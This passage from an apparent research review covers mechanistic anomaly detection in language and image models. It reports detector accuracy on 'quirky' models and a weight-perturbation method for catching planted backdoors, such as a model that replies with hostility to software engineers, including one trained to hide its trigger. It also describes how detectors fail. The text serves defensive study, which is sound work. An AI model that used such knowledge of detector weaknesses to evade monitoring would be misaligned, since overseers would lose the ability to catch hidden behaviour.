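where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on trusted examples. It measures distance relative to normal variation. If trusted activations vary by about 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 5 counts as 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

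Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared many detectors on two models. They fitted the detectors to easy questions and tested them on hard ones with unfamiliar names. The table gives the AUROC averaged over detectors. A dash means Llama did not learn to answer the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect.

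| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | – |
| Inference between sentences | 0.736 | – |
| Science questions | 0.524 | – |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but was unreliable on other tasks. Choosing the best detector for each task improved results, reaching 0.760 on sentiment with Mistral, but requires labelled anomalies. On science questions, nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one, an unintended change that probably made normal answers look unusual too.

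On modular addition, the detectors averaged 0.878 for Mistral even though the model had not learned to answer the two groups of names differently. They must have been responding to something in the prompt or its internal representation that made no difference to the answer. In a deployed system, these detections would all be false alarms.

Using several methods together brought little benefit. Activation-based detectors did well and badly on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores. Detectors based on how much each attention head affected the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. Simply combining the two kinds did not improve performance, so they did not provide the independent signals that joint alarms require.

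### Hidden triggers

The strongest recent results come from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Instead of examining activations, they test whether a new answer depends on the same weights as trusted ones:

1. Start from the trained model and make a long series of small random changes to its weights.
2. After each change, measure how well the model still predicts its own original answer to the new input, and do the same for each trusted example.
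3. Calculate how closely the rises and falls in these losses match. A low average correlation suggests an unusual mechanism.

If a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, damaging its wing detector should raise the losses on most aeroplane pictures together. It should affect the loss less on a picture that the model classifies as an aeroplane because of a planted checkerboard pattern.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that researchers plant during training. In one test, a model gave a hostile reply if the user's biography identified them as a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best detector based on activations. When the researchers trained a model to hide its trigger from such detectors, the scores were 1.000 and 0.910.

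The method was much weaker on image models when only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger. The evaluation score combines the reduction in successful attacks with any loss of normal accuracy, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The method's best detector that judges images one at a time scored 0.63, and the best existing defence scored 0.59. When 5% of the images contained the trigger, the scores were 0.93 and 0.83. Part of the drop may occur because a rare trigger works less well, which leaves fewer attacks to prevent.

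The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per response on a two-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on an eight-billion-parameter one. Detectors based on activations took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model.

A developer must also choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, accepting a 5% false-alarm rate on trusted data. If one response in a hundred used a shortcut, only about 17% of alarms would be correct at that rate, even if the detector caught every shortcut.

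### When the shortcut is the normal reason

Backdoors are probably easier to detect than most shortcuts because they stay inactive on ordinary data. Keenan and colleagues' theoretical argument depends on this, since they assume that the unusual mechanism uses weights that barely affect normal performance. But the background shortcut in Waterbirds is active on nearly every training image and produces most of the correct answers.

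If the trusted examples are ordinary Waterbirds images, the network may normally answer "waterbird" because of the water. An anomaly detector would then accept a landbird on water that the network misclassifies for the same reason. It might also flag a waterbird in a forest that the network classified correctly from the bird itself. The trusted set has to contain examples in which the network is known to use the intended solution, and correct answers alone don't establish that.

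Even a little contamination can weaken detection somewhat. In one experiment by Keenan and colleagues, AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for one version of their method and from 0.984 to 0.931 for another when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images. By comparison, 95% of the training images in the Waterbirds dataset fit the shortcut.

Daniels and colleagues try to avoid choosing a normal reason in advance. Their method, ACE, trains two classifiers that both fit the labelled images. It also finds the new, unlabelled images on which the classifiers disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those images. If one classifier relies slightly more on the bird and the other on the background, this training should increase that difference.

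On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 51.1% with ordinary training to 70.9%. The second classifier also identified the background correctly in 90.7% of images, although it was trained without background labels. Anyone looking at the images on which the two classifiers disagreed would have a good chance of noticing that the background was the difference.

The method needs some new images in which the bird and background conflict, and a rough estimate of how common they are. When Daniels and colleagues assumed that at least 10% of the new images had this conflict, instead of at least 50%, worst-group accuracy was only 53.9%. The two classifiers can also learn to disagree about something unrelated to the bird or the background. A person still has to decide which classifier performs the intended task, though a few labelled examples may be enough to do this.
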